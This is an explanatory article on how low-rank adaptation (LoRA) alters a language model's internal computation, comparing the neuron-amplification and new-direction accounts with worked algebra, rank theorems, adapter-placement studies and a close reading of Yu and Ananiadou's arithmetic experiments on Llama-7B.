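# What low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes inside a fine-tuned language model

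## LoRA, feed-forward neurons and the two accounts of what changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network with fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning needs. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a very large body of general text (the pretrained model) and trains it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better, such as turning questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices alongside some of them.

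Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), largely for practical reasons. A stored copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions need 35 terabytes. With LoRA, a hundred versions share one copy of the model and add about 35 megabytes each, for a total of roughly 354 gigabytes.

Researchers are less sure how the small matrices change the model's internal computation. Hu and colleagues called the mechanism "far from clear" in their conclusion, and researchers have since described it in two ways. One is that LoRA mainly strengthens or weakens existing units of the network, and the other is that it adds directions the pretrained model hardly used. Stating either precisely requires some background on how a language model computes.

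### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long vector, 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's Llama-7B. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. As Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, write it, the stream after layer l is

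x_l = x_(l−1) + A_l + F_l

where A_l is the output of the attention layer and F_l the output of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with one stored vector per vocabulary token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. (The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as much of this literature does.)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads (32 in Llama-7B). Each head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the same positions. Three weight matrices, the query, key and value projections (W_q, W_k, W_v), produce these vectors, and a fourth, the output projection (W_o), writes the result into the stream. When the model completes "3+5=",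 attention has to move information about the two digits to the position of the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer.

Much of what follows concerns directions in this stream. A layer reads a direction when its output depends on how far the stream points that way, as measured by a dot product. It writes a direction when it adds a multiple of that direction to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this picture of layers communicating through a shared stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes how earlier layers write features into subspaces of only a few dimensions and later layers read them from there.

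### Feed-forward layers as keys, values and coefficients

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function σ to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, developed a way of taking this apart, starting from a similarity that Sukhbaatar and colleagues had pointed out the year before. Each hidden unit, or feed-forward neuron, owns one vector from the first matrix and one from the second. The vector from the first matrix is the neuron's key, u_k, and determines what the neuron responds to. The vector from the second is its value vector, v_k, and is what the neuron writes. With x now standing for the stream as the feed-forward layer receives it, the neuron's activation is

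m_k = σ(u_k · x)

and the output of the whole layer, leaving out a possible bias term, is

F = Σ_k m_k v_k

The number m_k is the neuron's coefficient. It changes with every input, whereas the key and the value vector stay fixed once training ends. Llama-7B has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers. (Attention layers have keys and values too, but the shared names are a coincidence of vocabulary. A feed-forward neuron's key and value vector are fixed weights, and an attention layer computes its keys and values afresh from each text.)

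Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of text that produced the highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to text that broke off partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, but they saw only the strongest responses, and a neuron may behave differently at lower coefficients. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, so one neuron rarely determines the output alone.

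*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines how each neuron's value vector affects the model's token predictions. If one compares a value vector v_k directly with the stored vector e_w for a token w, the neuron multiplies that token's probability, before normalisation, by exp(m_k e_w · v_k). Doubling the coefficient m_k squares this factor. One value vector in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators could match 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. When the researchers manually raised the weight on just ten value vectors, the toxicity of GPT-2's text fell by almost half. Strengthening neurons that a model already has can evidently change its behaviour a good deal without any training.

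The formula for m_k needs a correction for many newer models. Llama uses a gated feed-forward layer, which computes each coefficient from two projections of the input:

m_k = σ(g_k · x) × (u_k · x)

Here g_k is a second input vector, the gate. The output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient, so the decomposition holds. But such a neuron has no single key, and its coefficient can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its value vector from the stream. Yu and Ananiadou write Llama-7B's layer in the simpler form, with one key per neuron.

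### What LoRA adds

Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. The pretrained layer computes Wx. With LoRA it computes

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

where A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. W stays frozen and training changes only A and B. The trained pair is the LoRA adapter, and the matrix that it adds, (α/r)BA, is the weight update, ΔW. The constant α sets the adapter's overall strength. Hu and colleagues fixed it once and did not tune it, since with their optimiser a change in α has roughly the effect of a change in learning rate.

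Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. B changes first, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B and so is zero while B is zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.

The rank r is the number of independent input-output direction pairs that the adapter can use. Call the rows of A a_1 to a_r and the columns of B b_1 to b_r. Then

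BAx = Σ_j (a_j · x) b_j

which has the same shape as the feed-forward sum, without the non-linear function. Each pair reads one direction, a_j, and writes another, b_j. An adapter of rank one can therefore change the matrix's output only along a single vector, however long it trains.

Earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues suggested that models can adapt to new tasks by moving within a small subspace of their weights. This led Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that the change in each weight matrix also has a low "intrinsic rank", so a low-rank update could be enough. They did not expect this to hold for every task. They thought that retraining the entire model could certainly do better if the task was in a different language from the one used in pretraining.

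For a matrix with d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning trains dk weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank r trains r(d + k). For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 of the full number.

LoRA trains few parameters, but the change it makes can still be large and widespread. The product BA is a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and in general almost none of its entries are zero. After training, one can add ΔW to W and discard A and B, so that the tuned model runs exactly as fast as the original. The merged matrix, W + ΔW, is an ordinary matrix that can be compared with W.

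In principle, an adapter can go on any weight matrix in the network, but Hu and colleagues put theirs on attention matrices and left the feed-forward layers frozen.

### Singular value decomposition

The standard tool for comparing matrices is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one input and one output, each pair with a strength. For example, the matrix M with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) sends the input (0, 1) to (3, 0), which is three times as long, and sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which has the same length. The strengths 3 and 1 are the singular values of M, and the directions are its singular vectors. Any matrix can be written this way, as Σ_i s_i p_i q_iᵀ, where the s_i are the singular values, the input directions q_i are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions p_i. A large s_i means that a unit input along q_i produces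 a large output along p_i. A weight update from an adapter of rank r has at most r singular values above zero.

Two rank-one updates to M illustrate the difference between the two accounts of LoRA. Adding 4 to the lower left entry gives rows (0, 3) and (5, 0). The singular vectors stay the same, but the pair that had strength 1 now has strength 5 and is the stronger of the two. Adding 3 to every entry of M instead gives rows (3, 6) and (4, 3). The largest singular value is then about 8.2, and its input direction is about (0.58, 0.81), a mix of the two original input directions.

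"New" therefore has a limited meaning here. The singular vectors of a full-rank matrix already span the whole space, so any direction an update introduces is a combination of them. The update can make such a combination a singular vector of the updated matrix, and this vector can be nearly at right angles to every old one. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal blend of all the old singular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

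### The two accounts

The amplification account is the claim that LoRA works mainly by changing the coefficients of neurons the pretrained model already has. In the sum F = Σ m_k v_k, the coefficients m_k change, while the value vectors v_k keep the same function. Yu and Ananiadou proposed the account in this form in 2024, based on a study of arithmetic in Llama-7B. They argue that an adapter trained on arithmetic improves the model by raising the coefficients of neurons that already favour the correct answer, such as a neuron whose value vector promotes "8" and "eight".

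Hu and colleagues proposed an earlier, related claim in the 2021 paper, that ΔW amplifies directions that are present but not emphasised in W. Their claim is about attention weight matrices, not feed-forward neurons, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence for the neuron version.

According to the new-direction account, LoRA makes the model read or write directions that the pretrained weights barely used. This account rests mainly on *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), which compared the singular vectors of matrices before and after training. The paper described strong singular vectors in LoRA-tuned matrices that resemble no single singular vector of the pretrained matrix, and named them intruder dimensions. It was contrasting LoRA with full fine-tuning, not arguing against the amplification account.

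The two accounts can both be correct, because they describe different parts of the model. A coefficient belongs to a neuron on a particular input, while a singular vector belongs to a weight matrix and does not depend on the input. For example, an adapter in an attention layer could write into the residual stream a direction that the pretrained weights hardly used, and the main effect might be to make an existing neuron ten layers later respond more strongly. The dispute is over how much of the change in behaviour depends on existing neurons and how much on such directions.

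The two accounts are also hard to tell apart because a direction that W contains but does not emphasise, in the 2021 LoRA paper's wording, is not far from one that W barely uses. Whether a large boost to such a direction counts as amplification or as something new depends on how weak the direction was in W and on how strongly W would act on a random direction. Without the second figure, the null baseline, the same measurement can support either account.

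### Forgetting and auditing

The answer matters for forgetting, the loss of general ability when a model specialises. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights frozen, but the running model uses W + ΔW on every input, including inputs unrelated to the new task. This weakens the common argument that LoRA protects against forgetting because those weights are frozen. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists this protection among the method's advantages.

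How much damage to expect, and where, depends on the mechanism. If the adapter amplifies existing neurons, side effects should appear on other texts that activate the same neurons, and the pretrained model alone could be used to find those texts in advance. If the adapter adds new directions, the damage depends on how often ordinary text produces activations along the directions the adapter reads, and on what the added output disturbs in later layers. Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that intruder dimensions are a cause of forgetting.

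Someone auditing a fine-tuned model has a related problem, because they must find out what the extra training did without knowing which prompts would reveal it. Under the amplification account, labels for the pretrained model's neurons remain useful, and the auditor can list the neurons whose coefficients moved. Under the new-direction account, those labels could leave out the important change, so it is better to examine the weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest one check of the weights that needs no data. Between two models that do equally well on the target task, they recommend the one with fewer intruder dimensions, which they consider less overfit. This helps in choosing between adapters, but an auditor could not use a low count to work out what either adapter had learned.

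## What an adapter can change, given where it is attached

Some of the disagreement between the two accounts comes down to algebra. A feed-forward layer's output is F = Σ m_k v_k, so fine-tuning can alter it through the coefficients, the value vectors or both. If m_k becomes m_k + Δm_k and v_k becomes v_k + Δv_k, multiplying out gives the change in output:

ΔF = Σ Δm_k v_k + Σ m_k Δv_k + Σ Δm_k Δv_k

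The first sum, the coefficient term, combines the old value vectors in new proportions. The second, the value term, is the contribution of the altered value vectors at the old coefficients. The third, the cross term, is zero unless at least one neuron's coefficient and value vector have both changed.

The cross term can be large. Suppose, for simplicity, that a value vector is a single number. If the coefficient rises from 1 to 3 and the value from 1 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 6. Of the 5 units of change, 2 come from the coefficient term, 1 from the value term and 2 from the cross term. There is no algebraic reason to assign the cross term's 2 units to either the coefficient or the value, so the percentage of a change attributed to coefficients depends on how one chooses to count the cross term.

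The decomposition applies to one layer at one token position. Which terms can differ from zero depends on which matrices have adapters.

### Adapters on attention matrices

If all the adapters are on attention matrices, the feed-forward weights stay frozen, so Δv_k is zero for every neuron and only the coefficient term remains. The keys are frozen too, but the coefficients can still change because the adapters change the stream that the keys are applied to. Let δ be the change in what an attention layer adds to the stream. If the layers below are unchanged, the coefficient of a neuron in the same layer goes from σ(u_k · x) to σ(u_k · x + u_k · δ) in the simpler formula without a gate. The input to σ rises if δ points along the neuron's key u_k and falls if δ points the other way.

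Feed-forward layers can therefore respond to an attention adapter only through their coefficients, regardless of the task or what the adapter has learned. But δ also stays in the stream, so once the feed-forward layer has added its own output, the total change is δ + Σ Δm_k v_k. Both parts feed into later layers and the final comparison with the vocabulary. If we ignore layer normalisation, δ alone shifts the score of a token w by e_w · δ. An attention adapter could in principle change a prediction mostly through this direct path rather than through feed-forward neurons.

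The attention matrices differ in how much they restrict δ. Each head in Llama-7B computes value vectors of 128 numbers, which W_o maps into the stream, so a single head can write only within a fixed subspace of 128 dimensions. Query and key adapters change how much a head takes from each position, and a value adapter changes what it takes, but only an adapter on W_o can move the head's output outside that subspace. The heads together may still cover the whole stream, so this limit applies to each head rather than to the layer. On the input side, query, key and value adapters can all make a head respond to a direction that previously did not affect it.

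Yu and Ananiadou trained 32 versions of Llama-7B on two-digit arithmetic, each with LoRA on a different attention layer and nowhere else. In the feed-forward layers, this training could change neurons' coefficients but not their value vectors. The results still show which coefficients rose and by how much, but the lack of change in value vectors is not evidence that LoRA tends to leave them alone.

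The same caution applies to *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), which used adapters on the query, key and value matrices. The researchers intervened on the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time and measured how far the prediction shifted. Feed-forward layers accounted for 58.4% of the effect and attention layers for 41.6%, and the feed-forward share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% across four datasets of Chinese, English, code and dialogue. Because the feed-forward weights were frozen, the adapters could change those layers' outputs only by changing their neurons' coefficients. The amplification account is a stronger claim because it also specifies which neurons' coefficients rise, and that cannot be inferred from where the adapters are attached.

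### Adapters on feed-forward matrices

An adapter on the input projection of a feed-forward layer changes the keys. With α/r set to 1, and B_kj for the entry in row k and column j of B, the new coefficient is

m_k′ = σ(u_k · x + Σ_j B_kj (a_j · x))

At rank one, every neuron in the layer receives the same signal, a · x, multiplied by its own fixed number, which may be negative. The value vectors stay as they were, so the whole change is again in the coefficient term. Yet the neurons now respond to a direction that may have had nothing to do with their old keys. This fits both accounts at once, because the model reads a new direction and expresses the result by turning old neurons up or down. (A gated layer has two input projections, the gate projection and the up-projection. An adapter on either of them also leaves the value vectors alone.)

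Only an adapter on the layer's output projection changes the value vectors. Most authors call this matrix the down-projection, since it maps a longer list of numbers to a shorter one. Its columns are the value vectors and its input is the list of coefficients, m. Again with α/r set to 1, a down-projection adapter gives

Δv_k = Σ_j A_jk b_j

and, if the coefficients stay the same,

ΔF = Σ_j (a_j · m) b_j

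Each a_j now responds to a pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons. The adapter's output always lies in the space spanned by b_1 to b_r, although different choices of B and A can give the same update.

Suppose a model's only adapter is on the down-projection of one layer. For a given text, that layer's coefficients stay the same because nothing before the down-projection has changed, so the layer has only a value term. Every later layer has frozen value vectors but a changed input, so it has only a coefficient term. If several layers have adapters on their down-projections, all three terms can appear in every adapted layer after the first.

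A value term can arise without a new direction. If b is parallel to v_k and A is zero everywhere except at neuron k, the adapter only makes v_k longer, which is equivalent to multiplying the neuron's coefficient by a constant. Sorting a change into the three terms therefore does not by itself decide between the two accounts.

### A worked example

Take a feed-forward layer with three neurons that writes into a stream of two dimensions. Its value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). On some input the coefficients are 2, 0 and 1, so the output is

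2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1)

We now add a rank-one adapter to the down-projection, with A = (0.5, 0, 0), B = (−1, 2) and α/r = 1. The adapter multiplies the first coefficient by 0.5, which gives 1, and adds 1 × (−1, 2) to the output, which becomes (2, 3). This is equivalent to changing the first neuron's value vector from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) while keeping the coefficients the same.

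An attention adapter could produce the same output with all three value vectors frozen. If it changes the coefficients to 1, 2 and 1, the layer's output is

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (2, 3)

Coefficients of 2, 3 and 0 also give (2, 3), as do coefficients of 0, 1 and 2. So someone who saw only the output move from (3, 1) to (2, 3) could not tell whether a value vector had changed direction or some neurons had become more active, or which neurons those were.

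The ambiguity arises because the layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions (11,008 against 4,096 in Llama-7B). If the value vectors span the stream, as that many random vectors would, then changing only the coefficients can produce any change in output, and can do so in infinitely many ways, which form a space of 11,008 − 4,096 = 6,912 dimensions. A real adapter cannot choose all the coefficients independently, since they all depend on the same 4,096 numbers in the stream. The combinations it can reach depend on the keys, and they cannot be determined from the output either.

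Comparing outputs on more inputs may not show whether an adapter has added a new output direction or only changed the coefficients of existing neurons' output vectors. A rank-one adapter on the down-projection always adds a multiple of the same vector b. A rank-one adapter on the input projection can produce the same pattern in a layer that uses ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, this adapter changes the output by (a · x) Σ b_k v_k, where b_k is here the adapter's multiplier for neuron k, v_k is that neuron's output vector, and the sum runs over the active neurons. The change is always a multiple of one vector, which may not resemble any single v_k because it can combine thousands of small coefficient changes. Researchers have to examine the coefficients and the weights themselves to tell the two cases apart.

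### Rescaling, input-dependent changes and silent neurons

"Turning a neuron up" can mean several things, and adapters are not equally capable of all of them.

The simplest change is fixed rescaling, which multiplies a neuron's coefficient by the same constant on every input. A few fine-tuning methods learn only these constants. LoRA can rescale a small number of neurons, for example when a down-projection adapter lengthens neuron k's value vector, v_k, but its low rank prevents it from rescaling many. Rescaling 1,000 neurons whose value vectors are linearly independent requires a rank-1,000 update to the down-projection.

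A low-rank adapter can make input-dependent changes much more easily. A rank-one adapter on an attention output projection adds a multiple of a single vector b to the residual stream, which can raise the coefficients of thousands of neurons whose keys point partly along b. The multiple depends on the text, so the adapter might strengthen a neuron on arithmetic prompts but weaken it or leave it unchanged elsewhere. No single number then describes how fine-tuning changed the neuron, and an average over arithmetic prompts describes its behaviour only on those prompts.

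A neuron that was inactive is harder to classify. In the worked example, the second neuron's coefficient went from 0 to 2, which rescaling cannot do. Rescaling the other two neurons could reach (2, 3) only with factors of −0.5 and 3, which would reverse the first neuron's effect. An attention or input-projection adapter can activate an inactive neuron, but a down-projection adapter cannot, because a coefficient of zero cancels any change to the neuron's value vector. A down-projection adapter can, however, make an active neuron write the inactive neuron's value vector.

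This can be read as amplification, since the adapter changed the coefficient of a neuron that already existed and may have been active on other text. But the pretrained model was not using that neuron's value vector at all on this input, which is close to what the new-direction account describes. In Llama-7B the non-linear function is smooth and coefficients are seldom exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent. Ratios are a poor guide near zero, because a coefficient that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has grown tenfold but still contributes very little.

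### What a given rank can represent

An adapter's rank also limits what it can change. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) prove theorems about what rank is enough for an adapted model to compute exactly the same function as a target model.

Suppose a frozen model has L linear layers, whose combined effect is the matrix product W_L…W_1, and the target is a single matrix. All the matrices are D × D. Let E be the difference between the target and the frozen product. If every layer gets an adapter of rank R, the smallest error the adapted model can reach is the (RL + 1)-th largest singular value of E. The ranks of the adapters therefore add up across layers, and together the adapters can correct a difference of rank RL.

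To extend this to ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee choose biases (constants added before the ReLU) large enough to keep the units in some layers active on every input. Those layers then behave as linear ones, and a group of them can imitate each layer of the target. For a network of width D, it is enough that

R ≥ D × (depth of target) / (depth of frozen model)

when the frozen depth is a multiple of the target depth. A frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 could match any four-layer target of the same width with adapters of rank 512.

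For a transformer and a target of the same size, the threshold is D/2, rounded up. It is halved because some matrices affect the result only through their product. For instance, queries and keys matter only through their dot products, so adapters of rank R on both the query and key matrices can change the combined matrix by rank 2R. At D = 4,096 the threshold would be 2,048, far above the ranks in common use. That rank is enough even for a target with unrelated random weights, and the rank needed falls as the frozen model gets closer to the target.

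The result assumes that every weight matrix is square and invertible, as are certain combinations of them. Random matrices meet the invertibility requirement with probability 1, but the feed-forward matrices of Llama-7B are not square. The result also requires trainable biases and adapters on the attention matrices, the last feed-forward down-projection and the model's final output matrix. The model has no skip connections, so each layer replaces the stream, whereas a layer in a real transformer adds to it.

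Skip connections matter most for the two accounts because of how Zeng and Lee's proof works. They leave the value vectors frozen in every feed-forward layer except the last, even if the target model's value vectors are completely different. After each layer, the adapted model's activations are a linear transformation of the target's, and the adapters in the next attention layer undo that transformation. Frozen value vectors therefore hardly restrict the adapted model in this simplified transformer. In a real transformer, skip connections also carry forward the outputs of all earlier layers, which have not gone through that transformation, so the proof does not apply as it stands.

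The theorems show that suitable adapters exist, but not that training finds them. In tests on networks of width 16, where the predicted threshold was rank 8, Zeng and Lee found that the error fell to nearly zero at rank 8, and at a lower rank if the frozen network had been pretrained on the target's data. For ReLU networks at lower ranks, gradient training found better adapters than the proof's construction, so the construction is not optimal there. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) derives the loss that gradient descent reaches at each rank. Yang and colleagues summarise a result for fine-tuning that changes the weights so little that the model is almost linear in them. In that regime, full fine-tuning on N examples already has a solution of rank at most about √N, or roughly 100 for 10,000 examples.

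*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the error at each rank for attention, measured on inputs from the task. The rank needed to reproduce the function on those inputs can differ from the rank one would infer from the singular values of the weight update. For example, an update might have a large singular value for an input direction that never occurs in the task. Researchers therefore have reason to be careful when inferring an adapter's function from its singular values.

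Where the trained weights are placed can also matter more than how many there are. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random ReLU network is frozen, no amount of training in the later layers can make the network match even a one-layer target. If the first layer outputs only zeros for several different inputs, the later layers must produce the same output for all of them. A transformer's residual stream carries the input past each layer, so this kind of information loss is less of a risk.

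### Which matrices people adapt in practice

Many papers followed Hu and colleagues in adapting attention alone, but practice has moved towards adapting everything. *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, is an influential argument for this. They trained Llama and Qwen models with adapters in different places and tried a range of learning rates for each, so that a badly chosen rate would not decide the comparison. Attention-only adapters did clearly worse than feed-forward-only adapters, and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results.

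On Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward adapters of rank 128 did better than attention adapters of rank 256, though both have about the same number of parameters (0.24 billion and 0.25 billion), so size does not explain the result. The pattern held for a Qwen model in which each token passes through only some of many feed-forward networks, and for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the mathematics experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank one, so the theoretical thresholds constrain some real tasks very little. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-one adapter for the model has 3 million parameters.

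The advice has spread to the documentation of Hugging Face's TRL training library, which includes a guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, to reproducing the results. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters on both attention and feed-forward matrices in most or all layers as common practice. Interpretability studies with attention-only adapters have therefore examined a setting in which feed-forward value vectors cannot change, while many adapters now in use can change them in every layer.

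*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested adapters that stored the content of documents so that the model could answer questions without having the text. Adapters on only the feed-forward layers scored 0.207 on a dataset of stories and 0.231 on one of medical records, compared with 0.208 and 0.221 for adapters on all the linear layers. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer. The paper takes this as support for the idea that such adapters work as factual memory inside the feed-forward layers. That is close to saying that feed-forward adapters do better because new value vectors are useful, a conclusion that may not be warranted.

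Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the advantage of adapting the feed-forward matrices may instead come from their larger number of weights. Early in fine-tuning, the effect of a training step depends on dot products between gradients, and the matrices with the most weights usually contribute most to them. In Llama-7B, a layer's three feed-forward matrices have about 135 million weights and its four attention matrices about 67 million. If this explanation is right, the advantage has nothing to do with memory. Neither comparison separates the effect of changing coefficients from that of changing value vectors, because a feed-forward-only adapter usually covers the input projections as well as the down-projection. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found adapting the up-projection particularly effective. Adapting that matrix alone leaves every value vector frozen.

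The best location also varies between models. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) selected the 10,000 most useful adapter parameters in each of several models. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 83% of the selected parameters were in the value and output matrices of attention. In a Llama model with 3 billion, 92% were in the feed-forward down-projection. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) studied two small models that combine attention with recurrent layers, which process text one step at a time, and found that adapters worked best on the attention layers.

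Zhang and colleagues narrowed the location furthest. Before training, they estimated how much gradient each possible adapter would receive, and found a sharp peak at the down-projection of a single early layer (layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, counting from 0). They then trained only one adapter, at that location. With 1.2 million parameters instead of 167.8 million, it averaged 64.2 on mathematics, coding and conversation tests, against 62.6 for adapters throughout the model. Some of this lead comes from doing less damage to the model's existing abilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untuned model scored 85.3, the broadly adapted one 81.5 and the one with a single adapter 86.4. After general instruction tuning, the single adapter averaged 61.8, barely above the untuned model's 61.0, while the broadly adapted model averaged 58.2.

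In that model, the value vectors can change in only one layer. The thirty layers above it keep their pretrained feed-forward weights, so their feed-forward output can change only through the coefficients on the value vectors.

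## Neuron coefficients before and after fine-tuning

If a model's only adapter is in an attention layer, the feed-forward value vectors stay frozen, so the amplification account is fairly easy to check. One can run the same prompt through the base and fine-tuned models, record every neuron's coefficient, and see which ones increased. Yu and Ananiadou did this for arithmetic in Llama-7B, and most of the evidence for the neuron version of the account comes from their work.

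### Comparative neuron analysis

The LoRA study grew out of a search for the parts of Llama-7B that do arithmetic. The researchers switched off each of the model's 1,024 attention heads in turn, by setting its parameters to zero, and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems each time. The intact model solved 74.8% of them. Switching off a head usually lowered accuracy by 2% or less, and only three heads lowered it by 10% or more when switched off. Without head 22 of layer 17 (layers are numbered from 0), accuracy on addition fell from 96.8% to 42.9%. Without head 19 of layer 14, accuracy on division fell from 51.4% to 13.8%.

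Comparative neuron analysis was developed to explain how a single head could matter so much. It calculates an importance score for each feed-forward neuron under two conditions and ranks the neurons by how much their scores differ. The conditions can be two versions of a model given the same prompt, or one model given two prompts. For example, one neuron whose value vector favours "nurse" and "secretary" had a coefficient of 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a".

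The importance of neuron k is the amount by which its output raises the log probability of w, the token that the model finally predicts:

importance = log p(w | x + A + m_k v_k) − log p(w | x + A)

Here x + A is the stream as the feed-forward layer receives it. The probabilities come from comparing the stream at that point directly with the vocabulary vectors, as if the model had no later layers. This shortcut avoids rerunning the model without each of Llama-7B's 352,256 feed-forward neurons in turn, which would take too long.

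Writing out the probabilities shows what the score measures. If p_t is the probability of token t before the neuron adds its output, then

importance = m_k e_w · v_k − log Σ_t p_t exp(m_k e_t · v_k)

The first part is how much the neuron raises the score of w. The second is roughly the average amount it raises the scores of all tokens, weighted by how likely they already are. A neuron's importance therefore also depends on the state of the stream. If a neuron adds 1 to the score of w and nothing to any other token's, its importance is 0.84 when w starts with a probability of 10%, but 0.07 when w starts at 90%. This measure of importance also leaves out any effect the neuron has by activating neurons in later layers.

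For the prompt "3+5=", the analysis identified three neurons whose value vectors favour tokens such as "8", "eight" and "acht". They are 28_3696, 25_7164 and 19_5769, where the first number is the layer and the second is the neuron. Switching off head 22 of layer 17 reduced the coefficient of 28_3696 from 6.21 to 0.95 and its importance from 0.82 to 0.13. The neuron then multiplied the probability of "8" by about 1.1 instead of 2.3. The coefficients of the other two neurons fell by about two thirds or more.

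Yu and Ananiadou then repeated this for all their one-digit additions and subtractions, choosing a separate set of neurons for each problem. Switching off the top 99 neurons in the otherwise intact model reduced its accuracy to zero. Keeping those 99 and switching off every other feed-forward neuron from layer 17 upwards lowered accuracy by only 3.9%, so a very small share of the neurons in these layers is nearly enough for these problems. Keeping only the top 99 worked less well elsewhere, lowering accuracy by 48.7% on one-digit division and by 37.5% on two-digit subtraction in another model, GPT-J.

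### Thirty-two adapters

Yu and Ananiadou thought that an adapter in an attention layer might work much like one of these heads, by activating later neurons that make the right answer more likely. They tested this with their 32 single-adapter versions of Llama-7B. They used 18,000 sentences of two-digit arithmetic for training and 2,000 for testing, including problems with negative answers, such as "3-5=-2", because the original model did badly on these. They trained each model for at most four epochs (passes through the data), using the best of three learning rates.

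The base model scored 62.96% on this test and all 32 fine-tuned models did better. Adapters in layers 1 to 9 brought accuracy to around 90%. The improvement shrank with each later layer from layer 10 onwards, apart from an irregular result at the last layer.

For "3+5=", they published the coefficients of the same three neurons in the base model and in five of the fine-tuned ones:

| Neuron | Base model | Adapter in layer 9 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 19 | Layer 20 |
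|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28_3696 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 25_7164 | 8.4 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| 19_5769 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

They also averaged the rise in coefficients over many problems, for the 10, 20, 30 and 50 most important neurons:

| Position of adapter | Top 50 | Top 30 | Top 20 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 9 | 42% | 49% | 57% | 59% |
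| Layers 10 to 16 | 29% | 36% | 44% | 53% |
| Layers 17 to 30 | 2% | 11% | 14% | 28% |

Coefficients rose in every group, and they rose most where accuracy was highest. Yu and Ananiadou based their amplification account on this pattern.

### Do the coefficients explain the improvement?

Because the value vectors were frozen, fine-tuning was bound to change some coefficients. Evidence for amplification therefore depends on which coefficients rose and by how much compared with coefficients in general. If an adapter in layer 5 raises most coefficients by 40%, a 42% rise in the important ones is unremarkable. Yu and Ananiadou don't report how much the coefficients of randomly chosen neurons rose.

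The choice of neurons also favours the conclusion. The paper does not specify whether it ranked neurons by their importance in the base model or by how much their importance changed after fine-tuning. Ranking by change would be nearly circular, since a frozen neuron's importance can rise only if its coefficient or the rest of the residual stream changes. With either ranking, an average over neurons that favour the right token would miss corrections that the adapter makes by lowering the coefficients of neurons that favour wrong tokens.

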